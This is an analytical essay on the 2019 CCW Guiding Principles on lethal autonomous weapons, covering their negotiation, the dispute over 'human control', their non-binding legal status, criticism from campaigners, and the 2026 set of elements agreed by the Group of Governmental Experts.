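# The 2019 Guiding Principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and How They Are Used

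## How the eleven principles were agreed and what they say

The Guiding Principles on lethal autonomous weapons are eleven short paragraphs, lettered (a) to (k), about weapons that can select and attack a target without human intervention. States adopted them by consensus in Geneva in November 2019, at a meeting that included China, Russia and the United States. The main points are that the existing law of war covers such weapons and that people remain accountable for using them.

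The states were meeting as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty whose bans and restrictions are set out in separate protocols, each covering a particular kind of weapon. Protocol III, for instance, restricts incendiary weapons, and Protocol V deals with unexploded shells and bombs left after a war. A state that joins the treaty chooses which protocols to accept. By 2026 the treaty had 128 parties, formally called the High Contracting Parties. They meet once a year and, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, hold a Review Conference every fifth year.

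No protocol deals with autonomous weapons. Informal talks about them began in 2014, and at the Review Conference of 12–16 December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to take the matter further, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on the Group's 2017 meeting. The name is a little misleading, because every party to the treaty is a member and chooses its own delegates, such as diplomats, officers, lawyers and engineers. States outside the treaty, international organisations, academics and campaigners may also attend, according to *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

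Both the Group and the annual meeting decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. In *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (2019), Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that campaigns for a ban on these weapons, describes the rule as "an absolute veto" in the hands of every state. The phrase is hostile but fair. Any text agreed this way is roughly the most that the least willing government would accept, which explains much of the wording below.

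International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Six states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, set out its main rules on attacks in a later paper to the Group, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022). The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians. All three rules require judgement about a particular place and moment, and a weapon that chooses its own targets makes it less clear who exercises that judgement and when.

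A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is roughly a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. This definition is approximate because the parties had not agreed on one when they adopted the principles.

### From ten "possible" principles to eleven

Most of the text dates from 2018, when the Group met on 9–13 April and 27–31 August under Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador. Its report, the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (23 October 2018), lists ten principles in paragraph 21 under the heading "Possible Guiding Principles". They set out the points on which delegations had converged, and the Group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

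In 2019 two things happened, and accounts of the principles often run them together.

The first was the work of the Group itself, which met on 25–29 March and 20–21 August with Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia in the chair. The parties had given it seven formal days, three fewer than the year before, and the chair added three days of informal sessions. The last sitting ran until 03:08 on 22 August, according to Acheson. At that sitting the Group dropped the word "possible", kept the ten paragraphs and added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction. It could not adopt the eleven principles on behalf of the treaty's members. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), it recommended that the High Contracting Parties endorse them.

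The parties endorsed the principles at their annual meeting of 13–15 November 2019. The decision is in paragraph 31 of the meeting's report, document CCW/MSP/2019/9 of 13 December, and the principles are in Annex III; the French version is the United Nations' *Rapport final* (2019). In the same paragraph, the parties instructed the Group to take the principles into account in its later work and left it free to develop them further. It is therefore correct to say either that the Group affirmed the principles in August 2019 or that the parties endorsed them in November 2019, but these were separate acts. Only the November decision came from the parties' annual meeting, to which the Group reports.

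The parties adopted the November report by consensus "after considerable debate", according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. The hard bargaining was about the Group's future work. Reaching Critical Will (2019) reported that the Group had left open in August how long it would meet over the following two years, and Russia alone opposed the thirty days that almost everyone else wanted. The parties settled on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021. They also argued over whether the Group might "develop" a framework for these weapons or merely consider one, and eventually agreed to include "develop".

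The 2019 list keeps the wording of all ten paragraphs from 2018. The campaign group Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the new paragraph (c) was the only addition. The 2018 paragraphs (c) to (j) therefore became (d) to (k), so "principle (c)" means accountability in a 2018 speech but human-machine interaction in a 2020 one.

### The quarrel over "human control"

Paragraph (c) also caused the Group's sharpest dispute over wording. In 2018 delegations had "generally viewed human control as core concept" for the talks, according to the chair's summary attached to that year's report, and most states still used the term "human control" in 2019. Australia and the United States objected that people could understand "control" in different and even contradictory ways, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter of SIPRI's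 2020 yearbook. Australia proposed a "system of control", meaning the whole apparatus by which its armed forces direct a weapon from design through training to use. The United States preferred "human judgement", the term in its Defense Department directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force.

The difference between human control and human judgement is practical as well as legal. A call for human control may well mean that a person must be able to watch the weapon during an attack and call it off. Judgement can be exercised earlier, when a commander assesses the situation and decides to launch. The chair's summary for 2019 shows that delegations disagreed on this point. Several held that control depends on being able to intervene once the weapon is active. Others answered that many weapons already in service allow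 no supervision in real time, and that there is always a moment after which nobody can intervene.

Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom proposed alternatives to "human control", such as human responsibility, supervision, involvement and authority, but none was adopted. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the Group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its report at the US delegation's insistence, despite criticism from Brazil and Costa Rica, among others. "Human-machine interaction" became the umbrella term, and under it the word "control" remained only in the phrase "elements of control and judgement".

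Acheson also blames France, Russia and the United Kingdom, saying that they too objected to any mention of human control, including in the new principle, while Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore it. Acheson is a campaigner and the account is angry, but it is detailed and fits the SIPRI version well enough if one government pressed hardest and some others were content to let it. France's objection was odd because its own armed forces minister had said earlier that year that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine able to "escape any form of human control". In the early hours of 22 August, the Americans said they were open to discussing human control at later meetings.

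The ten principles of 2018 never contained the phrase "human control". The phrase disappeared from the report around them and did not make it into the new principle, (c). Not everyone saw this as a defeat. In a statement to the November meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed the new principle as a complement to the other ten, and it was generally positive about the year's work (ICRC, 2019).

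### The text, paragraph by paragraph

In a paragraph before the list, the Group affirms that international law, in particular the UN Charter and IHL, and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its continued work. The Group also notes that the new technologies may pose challenges to IHL, and repeats the reservation from 2018 that everything below is "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". This reservation allowed governments with opposite aims to accept the same text, because agreeing to it did not require them to give up their position for or against a treaty.

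The principles then run as follows.

- (a) IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including LAWS that states might develop and use. With "continues", the parties present this as law that already exists.
- (b) Human beings must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States should bear this in mind over a weapon's entire life cycle, from design onwards.
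- (c) Human-machine interaction, in whatever form and at whatever stage of a weapon's life, should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. How much interaction there should be, and of what quality, depends on such things as the operational context and what the weapon can do.
- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using any emerging weapon that falls under the CCW. One means is to operate it "within a responsible chain of human command and control", a military expression for the line of people who give and carry out orders.
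- (e) A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. This is the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires, and the wording follows that article closely.
- (f) Those who develop or buy such weapons should consider their physical security, safeguards against hacking and against false data fed to the system, the danger that terrorists get hold of them, and the danger that they spread.
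- (g) Risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risks found, should be part of designing, developing, testing and deploying emerging technologies in any weapon.
- (h) States should consider how the technology might help them uphold IHL.
- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, that is, treat it as if it had human qualities.
- (j) Talks and measures under the CCW should not hamper progress in, or access to, the peaceful uses of "intelligent autonomous technologies".
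- (k) The CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the issue, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

Principle (b) is easy to misquote because the words "responsibility" and "accountability" appear so close together. Under (b), humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to a machine. A Brazilian statement to the Group described accountability as "legal answerability over one's actions and choices". Principle (b) does not require a human to control the weapon or to take each decision to fire.

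Some of the later principles are easier to understand if one knows what different states wanted. Principle (h) reflects an argument that Russia and the United States made in the Group, that autonomous weapons could improve respect for the law, for example by applying force more precisely. Brazil, Chile and Pakistan were among the states that feared the opposite. The French version of (h), translated from the English, has a slightly different meaning. It says that states should consider any use of the technology within the framework of respect for IHL, which sounds more like a limit than an invitation. Principle (i) supports (b), since talking about a weapon that "decides" makes it easier to forget the person who is accountable for it. Principle (k) uses "an" rather than "the", so it does not exclude other forums, which campaigners were already threatening to use.

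The principles also differ in their verbs. Only (b), (d) and (e) use "must". The practical advice in (f) and (g) uses "should", as does (c), the only paragraph about how people and weapons are to work together.

### What is missing

The principles do not define lethal autonomous weapons systems. In 2018 some delegations called a working definition essential, and others thought the Group could manage without one. Suggested definitions ranged from any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention to machines that learn and adapt once deployed. By 2019 states generally agreed that autonomy is a spectrum and that the relevant functions are selecting and engaging targets. India wanted to treat the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too narrow. At the late-night session in August, Russia insisted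 that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons, arguing that many existing weapons already have it. The drafting partly avoids the problem because principles (a), (b) and (g) cover weapons systems generally, so they apply however autonomous weapons are defined. Others, including (c), rely on the phrase "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", which two governments can endorse with quite different machines in mind.

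The principles also do not prohibit any weapon or any use. In August 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the parties negotiate a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that would oblige the states accepting it. Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States replied that existing IHL was enough. The principles do not resolve this disagreement.

Principle (c) sets no minimum level of control. In 2019 states could not agree on the type or degree of control required at each stage of a weapon's life, and the principle lists factors to consider without saying what control they call for. A government that keeps an operator watching throughout an attack can claim to follow it, as can one that relies on careful testing and a commander's decision to launch, provided the weapon's use is lawful.

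The principles also don't mention human rights law. The opening paragraph singles out the UN Charter and IHL, though the phrase "applicable international law" in (c) and (d) could include human rights law for any state that thinks it applies. The United Nations summary of the 2019 talks records only "a range of views" on whether human rights law was relevant to the Group's work. IHL applies in armed conflict, so the omission matters most outside it. If a police force or border guard used such a weapon in peacetime, human rights law would be the main body of international law on when they may kill.

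## What the principles oblige states to do

The Guiding Principles do not by themselves oblige any state to do anything. Some of them restate duties that states already have under treaties or under customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states follow them in the belief that they must. It is fair to call those parts of the text "settled law", but only because the duties were already binding. The existence of this law does not show that a new treaty is unnecessary, although some governments argue that it does.

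### Why consensus did not make them binding

Adoption by consensus does not make the Guiding Principles law. CCW meetings adopt almost everything this way, including administrative documents. The United Nations catalogue entry for the November 2019 report lists the principles as one of four annexes, alongside a provisional agenda, a list of documents and the terms of reference of a working capital fund. No party blocked any of them.

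Parties that want binding rules could add a protocol on autonomous weapons to the existing five, as Angela Kane, formerly the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, has pointed out. It would bind each state that formally accepted it. In 1995 the parties adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons, before anyone had used one in war, according to a Human Rights Watch report on precedents for a treaty on autonomous weapons. A state that has accepted Protocol IV breaks a treaty if it fires such a laser at enemy soldiers, whereas a state that ignores principle (f) by buying an autonomous weapon without considering the risk of hacking does not break any treaty by that alone.

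The parties also adopted the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so nobody may later hold a state's agreement against it. A conference text can sometimes be evidence of customary law, if states adopt it to record what they believe the law to be. The reservation that opens the 2019 text makes it poor evidence of any new rule.

The principles were also addressed mainly to the Group. According to UNODA, the parties agreed on them "to guide the work of the Group". Principles (i) and (j) mention "potential policy measures" as still to come, and Human Rights Watch (2019) objected that the principles "do not themselves represent policy measures". The United States reads them a little more broadly, as a foundation for the talks that can also guide states in developing and using the technology, but even on this reading they do not oblige states to do anything.

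France and Germany used the principles for political advantage before the CCW parties had endorsed them. On 26 September 2019, foreign ministers from dozens of countries backed a declaration promoted by the two governments' Alliance for Multilateralism (Wareham and Kantack, 2020, *Report on Activities*). The declaration had the eleven principles attached and encouraged states to promote their worldwide application. Such a political declaration is a public promise without legal force. Richard Moyes, in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), noted drily that it let the two governments say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised, with the content unchanged.

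### Duties that exist with or without the principles

One way to find the existing law in the text is to ask what states would still have to do if a paragraph were deleted.

For principle (a), the claim of settled law is correct but limited. Every state would have to obey IHL when using an autonomous weapon even if the parties deleted the principle. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution govern how people conduct attacks, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes these rules as "technology neutral" and says the parties "reaffirmed" in 2019 that IHL applies. The UN General Assembly made the same point in 2023 and 2024.

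Much of principles (b) and (d) also rests on older law. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) states that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and that using a machine is not a basis for escaping legal responsibility.

For parties to Additional Protocol I, principle (e), on legal review, repeats a duty they already have under Article 36. That article binds only parties to the protocol, and the United States is not one of them. It carries out such reviews and calls them good practice, but less than a year after joining the consensus on (e), it wrote that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". The United States can therefore accept (e) without conceding that it has that duty. Moyes thinks the drafting allows for this, because (e) opens with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law" and so refers to whatever obligations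 each state has already accepted.

Legal review has limits even for states that are bound. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Austria told the Group in 2019 that each state conducts reviews at its own discretion, so the reviews do not build up an international standard. An international panel of scientists also said that machine-learning functions can be hard to review.

Turkey, which is also outside Additional Protocol I, was similarly careful about a later text, a set of elements for a possible agreement on LAWS that the Group adopted on 4 September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. It added that accepting the text did not mean acknowledging "settled rules of customary international law". These words come from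 the United Nations' speech-recognition transcript, which the UN does not treat as an official record.

Turkey was discussing the 2026 text, not the 2019 principles, but the two are closely comparable because both carry the "without prejudice" reservation. If a government can join a consensus while denying that the result records customary law, a government's silence in November 2019 does not prove that it accepted the principles as customary law.

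### Whether existing law is enough

In 2019 Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States still held that existing IHL was enough. Russia and the United States also opposed political measures, according to Wareham and Kantack. Russia had not changed its position by September 2026. At a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, its delegate said that IHL was fully applicable and that Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or prohibitions, according to another machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take.

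There is a reasonable case for this position. The rules on attacks are general so they can cover weapons nobody has invented yet, and they already outlaw any weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The United States adds that autonomous functions can make weapons more accurate, for example by letting a munition home in on a target an operator has picked. A badly drafted ban could rule out weapons that would have spared civilians.

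But a rule can apply without giving a clear answer. The rule against indiscriminate attacks applied to anti-personnel landmines for decades, yet states still found it necessary to restrict the mines and then ban them by treaty. The ICRC cites this history in the 2026 edition of its paper. It holds that existing law already forbids some autonomous weapons, but it wants new binding rules so that developers and commanders know the limits.

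The need for clarity is easiest to see with a weapon that attacks targets its operator did not know about when switching it on. The United States considers using such a weapon lawful under certain conditions. The operator might use it in an area that is itself a military objective, or use a system that performs reliably enough, such as one that shoots down incoming projectiles. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive, and the operator must take feasible precautions.

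The ICRC asks for more, saying that users must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. When the targets are people, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it.

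The United States and the ICRC both accept principle (a), so it cannot settle their disagreement. In a September 2020 statement to the Group, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), the US delegation suggested that the dispute over new law might rest on "different understandings of the requirements imposed by existing law". This is probably at least partly right, even though the existing law is supposed to be settled.

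States that want a treaty drew the opposite conclusion from the principles. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) reports that at that September 2020 meeting, Sri Lanka said the principles were neither meant to be a regulatory framework nor sufficient as one, and Algeria called for a legal foundation for them. Six years later, Austria was still asking for "legal clarity" and warned that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

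### What China agreed to

Consensus settles even less when governments have different weapons in mind, and China is the clearest example. On 13 April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would cover only their use, not their development or production. On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

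A few days earlier China had submitted a position paper describing what it meant by LAWS. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the description very narrow. It covered lethal weapons that act without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, and kill regardless of the target. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists the same features as marks of an "unacceptable" system and adds a fifth, the ability to learn on its own beyond what humans expect. China suggested that states could prohibit weapons with all five.

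Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and IHL already forbids it because it kills indiscriminately. Adding a working off switch would take it out of the category China proposed to ban. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, can be suspended at any time and comply with IHL, and each country would decide how to regulate them. China does not explain how it would treat a weapon between the two categories, such as one that cannot be recalled but does not learn.

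By assenting to the principles, China still accepted that IHL applies and that humans remain responsible, whatever it thinks LAWS are, because (a) and (b) do not depend on a definition of LAWS. It is harder to be sure what China accepted in (c), which does depend on one. A drone that picks its own targets but can be called back might fall outside the 2018 definition, and so outside (c). China did not draw that conclusion in its 2022 paper, where it asked for "necessary human-machine interaction" in acceptable systems too. Its assent does not show that it agrees with, say, Austria about which weapons need new rules.

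### The campaigners' criticism of the text

Moyes wrote the most detailed attack on the principles and went through them one by one. He argued that the parties defeated a "straw man" when they affirmed in principle (a) that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, because no state in the talks had claimed otherwise. Delegations could safely repeat the principle and avoid the harder question of where IHL stops and human rights law takes over. This is a fair account of the debate, but principle (a) is still of some use, because a government that later claimed the law did not cover its newest weapon would have to contradict a text it had accepted.

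Moyes makes a subtler objection to (h). The principle invites states to consider using the technology "in upholding compliance" with IHL, which presumes that it helps. Moyes argues that commanders can always comply, if only by not attacking, and the governments behind (h) do not admit that their commanders break the law now. It would be more honest to claim that a new weapon poses less risk to civilians than an older one, which Moyes accepts as "technically reasonable". This correction is a good one, and the American argument about accuracy still stands, though it should be tested for each weapon.

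The criticism is hardest to answer for principle (c). Moyes calls it "a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", since it links human-machine interaction to lawful use but gives little idea of what that interaction should be. Even the phrase "operational context" could mean the circumstances of a single attack or only that the weapon will be used at sea.

In June 2019 Wareham (2019), speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 112 organisations, called more guiding principles without new law "completely insufficient". Human Rights Watch complained that the principles never mention a treaty as a possible goal, although most participating states had asked for one. A year later, the coalition's *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) was more measured, saying that the principles were "on their own, not an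 adequate or appropriate response" and that nobody had intended them as an end in themselves. If so, their weakness is mainly a reason to criticise governments that present them as a finished result. The principles look better as an agenda for further talks. *Be bolder to prevent a future of killer robots* (Wareham, 2019) had described the 2018 version as encouraging, as a sign that the CCW could agree on something.

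Moyes also concedes that several paragraphs are useful. Principle (b) is a reminder that the rule of proportionality binds people and was never meant for a machine to apply, which some opponents of these weapons overlook when they complain that a machine cannot apply it. Principle (i) is a reminder of the same point. Principle (c) at least ties human involvement to compliance with the law and recognises that the setting and the technology both matter. Human Rights Watch has itself cited (c) in support of human control.

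Moyes disagrees with some allies over (d). Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an "accountability gap", in which nobody could fairly be held liable for what the weapon did. Moyes reads (d) as answering that if nobody is accountable, the fault lies in how people have organised the weapon's use, and the technology does not make the gap inevitable. But Moyes thinks (b) and (d) miss a better version of the worry, in which someone is accountable but not reasonably responsible.

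### Accountable but not reasonably responsible

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. It will search 300 square kilometres for armoured vehicles for six hours, out of radio contact. The armed forces have tested and approved it for missions of this size, the commander has followed the training, and intelligence reports show no civilians in the area. In the fifth hour it destroys a combine harvester that a farmer has covered in steel plate to protect against shrapnel. No test had included anything like it, and the commander could not have foreseen this.

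Under principle (b), accountability cannot pass to the drone. The commander is accountable under principle (d), as part of a responsible chain of command, and has to explain the strike to superiors, who can investigate and punish. To be reasonably responsible for the result, the commander must also have made a choice that led to it in a way a person in that position could have understood. The commander chose an area and a length of time, and the software matched the harvester to a target. In Moyes's terms, the institution had authorised a system with "excessive scope for action". Human Rights Watch (2018) makes the related point that it would be "legally difficult and often unfair" to blame a human for a robot's unforeseeable actions.

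The commander's explanation may well be good enough. The United States holds that decisions should be judged under IHL on the information available at the time, and that unintended harm to civilians from accidents or malfunctions is "not a violation of IHL as such". If the strike counts as an accident, the investigators can close the case without finding anyone at fault, and everyone will still have complied with principles (b) and (d).

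The ICRC would look at the launch instead. It likens using a weapon without being able to sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects to "blind firing", which is an indiscriminate attack. The commander could not have foreseen the harvester, but could perhaps have foreseen that in six hours, over so much ground, the drone would meet something the testers had not thought of. On this view, launching it with so few limits was already unlawful. The argument is strong if the commander had reason to doubt the system, but weaker if the testing was thorough and the intelligence sound, because the ICRC asks users to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes.

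In that case the people best placed to prevent the strike were those who approved six-hour missions. Principle (b) could apply to them, since it covers a weapon's entire life cycle, and the United States accepts that designers and the officials who authorise deployment are responsible for their own decisions under IHL. Moyes fears that responsibility spread over so many people may not "really fall anywhere at all", and that armed forces will slowly get used to this. In response, the ICRC proposes limiting how long such a weapon may operate and over how large an area, and requiring a human supervisor who can step in. The principles contain no such limits, so a six-hour search of 300 square kilometres is compatible with them if the attack is otherwise lawful.

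## What followed from the principles, 2019 to 2026

If the principles were progress, states should have built on them later. France and Germany claimed credit early with the Alliance for Multilateralism's declaration. Moyes objected that this let them count a promise as kept without adding anything to the text. But a text without new content can still be a useful starting point, and the later drafts are better evidence of whether this one was. By September 2026 the Group had agreed on a description of LAWS and on a requirement of human judgment, both missing in 2019. Two months later the parties failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

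### Trying to put the principles into practice

In 2020 several governments, including the United States, wrote commentaries on the eleven paragraphs. Brazil went further and submitted a working paper, *Operationalizing the Guiding Principles*, as a roadmap for the Group. A second Brazilian paper proposed working definitions of LAWS and of human control, which addressed two of the largest gaps in the 2019 text. Brazil was treating the principles as a list of work still to do. FUNAG, a foundation attached to Brazil's foreign ministry, published both papers with the proceedings of an international seminar.

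The Group did not finish that work. In 2021 it reached no consensus on conclusions, so the Review Conference of 13–17 December 2021 had no new substantive conclusions to endorse. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the parties extended the Group's work, and it met for ten days in 2022. Its new task was to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, again by consensus.

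In 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and four other states put forward a paper on principles and good practices. It mostly added detail to the 2019 principles. Principle (a) affirms that IHL applies, and the six governments spelled out what distinction, proportionality and precaution require of people who use these weapons. They presented their practical advice as good practice, which is optional for states, so the paper did not bring the two camps closer on whether new law was necessary.

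In 2023 the Group nearly agreed on more, but most of it was cut in a late-night session. Pakistan's delegate recalled in March 2026 that at one or two in the morning, delegates had to say whether they could live with each passage, and "we ended up deleting almost everything from the report," according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

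At their 2023 meeting, the parties responded with a more definite mandate, giving the Group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. Norway later stressed that the parties had asked for elements of an instrument, not just general thoughts about LAWS.

### The set of elements

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired thirty days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He worked from a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as the talks went on. In March 2026 he suggested putting the finished elements in an annex, as had been done with the principles in 2019. Austria liked the idea, and so did Pakistan, which wanted to protect the text from another night like that of 2023. The elements instead went into the conclusions of the Group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the Group adopted by consensus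 on 4 September 2026.

At the preparatory meeting a week later, India connected the elements to the 2019 principles most directly. Its ambassador said that the elements "build upon and concretize" the eleven principles, according to the United Nations transcript. India also wanted the Group to become a place where states compare how they carry out both texts at home. Most other speakers discussed only the elements. India's description is right about some of the new paragraphs, but a few are narrower than the principles they are supposed to develop.

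The clearest gain is paragraph 25, the first description of LAWS the parties have agreed on. It covers one or more weapons and the technology "operating together" with them, if the combination can find, choose and attack a target and cause death "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The parties call this a characterization, which commits them to less than a definition would.

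Paragraph 25 still makes it somewhat harder than it was in 2019 for governments to endorse the same words while meaning different weapons. China's 2018 description covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Under paragraph 25, a drone that picks its own targets would seem to count as LAWS even if an operator could recall it, because the test is whether it can complete the attack without intervention. China nevertheless welcomed the report's adoption.

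Aurel Sari is less satisfied in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that a weapon could do without, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery that can fire without it. The chair told delegates that the replacement, "operating together", meant the same thing in simpler words, but Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors and launchers, one device may spot the target, another confirm it and a third fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. This makes it hard to say in advance which parts make up the weapon, and so which parts a state must submit to legal review.

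The words about loss of life may also narrow the characterization. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) did not include them, and its description went straight from engaging a target to the absence of intervention. A drone that can only destroy unmanned radar stations might now fall outside the characterization. One that could also hit a crewed vehicle is presumably still covered, since the test is what the system is capable of. Ireland and Colombia both pointed to an interpretive declaration that the chair made to accompany the characterization, so at least some delegations thought the wording needed explaining.

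Principle (b) fared well. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed the draft, which stated that neither responsibility nor accountability can pass to machines. The ICRC told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report kept the point about accountability, and called its inclusion significant. But the Group did not resolve Moyes's harder case, in which a commander is accountable for a strike without being reasonably responsible for it. Mexico regretted the weak result on traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system came to attack something. Investigators would need this to work out who should answer for a mistake. The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a related complaint, summarised in the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), that current proposals do not close the enforcement gap when a weapon operates with no link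 to a human operator.

### From "human-machine interaction" to "control and human judgment"

The wording on the human role changed more. In 2019 the parties settled for "human-machine interaction" in principle (c). The 2026 elements require "control and human judgment" so that the use of LAWS complies with international law applicable in armed conflict.

Delegates spent a good part of the last week on the order of those words, as a United Nations transcript of the session shows. The draft had read "human judgment and control". Israel objected that people could take the phrase to mean continuous human control while the weapon operates, whereas people could also exercise judgment when designing the weapon, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. The United Kingdom supported reversing the order because armed forces control their weapons through many measures, and a person's direct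 control is only one of them. Portugal maintained that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

Each side in the 2019 dispute thus got the word it wanted and can still interpret it as before. According to Italy, people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which could allow a commander to do nothing after launch. The ICRC was closer to the British position on this point than its call for new law might suggest. It told the Group that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout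 the weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a human to intervene usefully.

The draft also listed measures for keeping control, such as restricting the kinds of target and the area and time in which a weapon operates. The ICRC saw them as a minimum that no state should treat as optional, and noted that they set no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. After the adoption, the ICRC complained that the report mostly recalled general rules of IHL and did not give developers and users specific guidance. The elements are more specific than principle (c) about who must exercise judgment and why, but they do not specify how much judgment is required. For example, the text still contains no figure that would rule out a commander sending a loitering munition to search 300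 square kilometres for six hours.

### What went in the last week

Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". At the last minute, a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to a text three years in the making, and important paragraphs had disappeared.

The chair deleted the former paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacturing among other things, and explained why on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript for that day. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies a treaty, and the chair thought "should" might weaken duties states already have, so he left the subject for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. France reminded everyone that the text was "not a treaty".

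More was later cut from the rolling text. Brazil said the final version left out reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had referred to. It also said the Group had failed to recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate or limit. Ireland regretted the absence of the role of ethical perspectives and the duty to review a system again after modifying it. Norway regretted the absence of a requirement that a human authorise any material change to a weapon's mission or targets.

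Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. The American delegation said instead that the Group had run out of time on subjects such as the review of modified systems. This explanation is partly credible, because Norway, which wanted a stronger text, also said that some measures had not been ready. But a lack of time does not explain the loss of passages on predictability that had been in the draft all along.

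Some of the cuts leave the 2026 text without points that the 2019 text covers. The principles open with a reference to "relevant ethical perspectives", but Human Rights Watch reports that the Group cut ethical considerations from the elements. It also reports that references to design and development, which principle (g) mentions, were removed. The chair still described measures for various stages of a weapon's life cycle, so the loss is partial.

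The range of law covered has also narrowed, though delegations and campaigners disagree about how much. Human Rights Watch says that only IHL remains. The chair, Brazil and Ireland all spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase from the CCW's preamble that Britain thought would cover every relevant obligation. Even this wider reading leaves out peacetime policing, which the "applicable international law" in principles (c) and (d) could include. A government that cares about human rights law therefore has a reason to keep citing the 2019 principles.

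### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", the same reservation as in 2019. It also recommended that the parties decide by consensus how the Group's work should continue.

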